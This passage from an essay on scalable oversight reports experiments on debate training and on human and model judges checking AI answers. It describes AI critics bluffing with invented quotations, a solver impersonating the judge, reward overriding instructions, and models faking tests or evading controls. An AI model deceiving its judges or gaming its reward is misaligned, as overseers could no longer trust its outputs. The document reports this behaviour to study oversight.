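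Kenton and colleagues then had the same model also play a critic, and rewarded it more the less the judge believed the solution. Accuracy rose to 75% and stayed there. Training directly on the right answers reached 77%, so the critic closed nearly half of the gap. But this worked only when the critic's replies were limited to at most 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches models to mislead the judge by default.

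When the experimenters weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic began to bluff, making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply once brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. This supports Hubinger's reliance on further rounds, although the model that replied here was rewarded for opposing the critic.

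A critic that knew the truth could still struggle to persuade the judge of it. In another test, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the experimenters rewarded it for reaching the right verdict itself, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, among models not trained to debate, a critic helped the judge only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.

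### Whether training leaves room for other aims

Kenton and colleagues also gave the models instructions that conflicted with their rewards. They told the solver to give wrong answers, and early in training it did, once writing that it was supposed to get the answer wrong. By the end it ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally, because correct solutions earned more reward. A critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, so the reward overrode good instructions as well as bad ones.

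A critic instructed to mislead the weakened judge did keep inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it. This fits the earlier suggestion that a preference may persist if it rarely reduces the model's reward. An instruction in a prompt is a mild test, though, because a preference picked up in earlier training might be harder to remove. Kenton and colleagues leave that question for later work.

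These results make it more plausible that a trained trader would pursue its assigned reward, but it could do so dishonestly. The solver that impersonated the judge was doing what its reward encouraged. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from AI developers and others of models that faked tests, left work incomplete or got around controls on what they could do. Such behaviour could come from pursuing a reward too literally or from some other aim, and observers often can't tell which from the behaviour alone.

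### People judging answers they can't easily check

A model can also mislead human judges without trying to deceive them. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4.

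The participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer it gave.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after researching the question. Their confidence rose less than when the model was right, so the research was of some use. But many participants took the absence of any contradiction as support for the model's answer. Experts reviewed the lists of suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the error.

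Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a chatbot had done better than either people or chatbots working alone. On the study's general knowledge questions, the participants who talked to the chatbot least were the most accurate. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy provides no oversight once the model knows more than the person about everything.

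In that experiment, GPT-4 gave its own best answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead assigned Claude Opus 4.5 a side to argue, which could be the wrong one. The judges were 507 members of the public, and the questions were about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

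| What the judges saw | Right beforehand | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 51% | 49% |
| Two models arguing for opposite answers | 41% | 58% |

People who questioned a single persuader ended up no better than random guessing, while those who read a debate improved significantly. But the two groups started from different levels and each had fewer than 100 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance. Hubinger's trader falls between the two cases because it is a lone persuader, but its reward gives it a reason to rebut itself.

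After a debate, judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. Judges who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. The combined vote of several judges, weighted by confidence, was right 46% of the time before the debate and 65% afterwards. Letting the judges discuss the question brought no measurable improvement in accuracy.

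Language models were less reliable judges than these results for people suggest. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after it heard from one persuader. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but gave most other models no clear benefit. Carro and colleagues therefore doubt that an operator would get the same result after replacing human judges with weaker models.

A model standing in for the judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, coding and other fields, in which experts have marked the errors. Some of the coding questions come with an argument that is right that a program is faulty but wrong about where the fault lies. A market that settled on the verdict alone would pay the same for that argument as for one that was right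 about both. An operator could use material like this to check what a judge has understood before trusting its verdicts in training.

### No known use in production

Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of October 2026, no leading AI laboratory was documented as using scalable oversight protocols in production. These protocols include debate, market making and other methods of supervising models that may outperform their supervisors. A laboratory could be using one without disclosing it. DeepMind's experiment shows that at least one developer is interested in debate.

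There is also little evidence to justify using these methods with human judges. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which people did better with such a protocol than by consulting a leading model that chose its own answer. The study by Carro and colleagues doesn't provide one, because the experimenters chose which answer the single persuader had to defend.

Human review is already falling behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the staff responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI assistance, and stop its development if nobody can. Hubinger's scheme is for cases where the judge could not give such an explanation.
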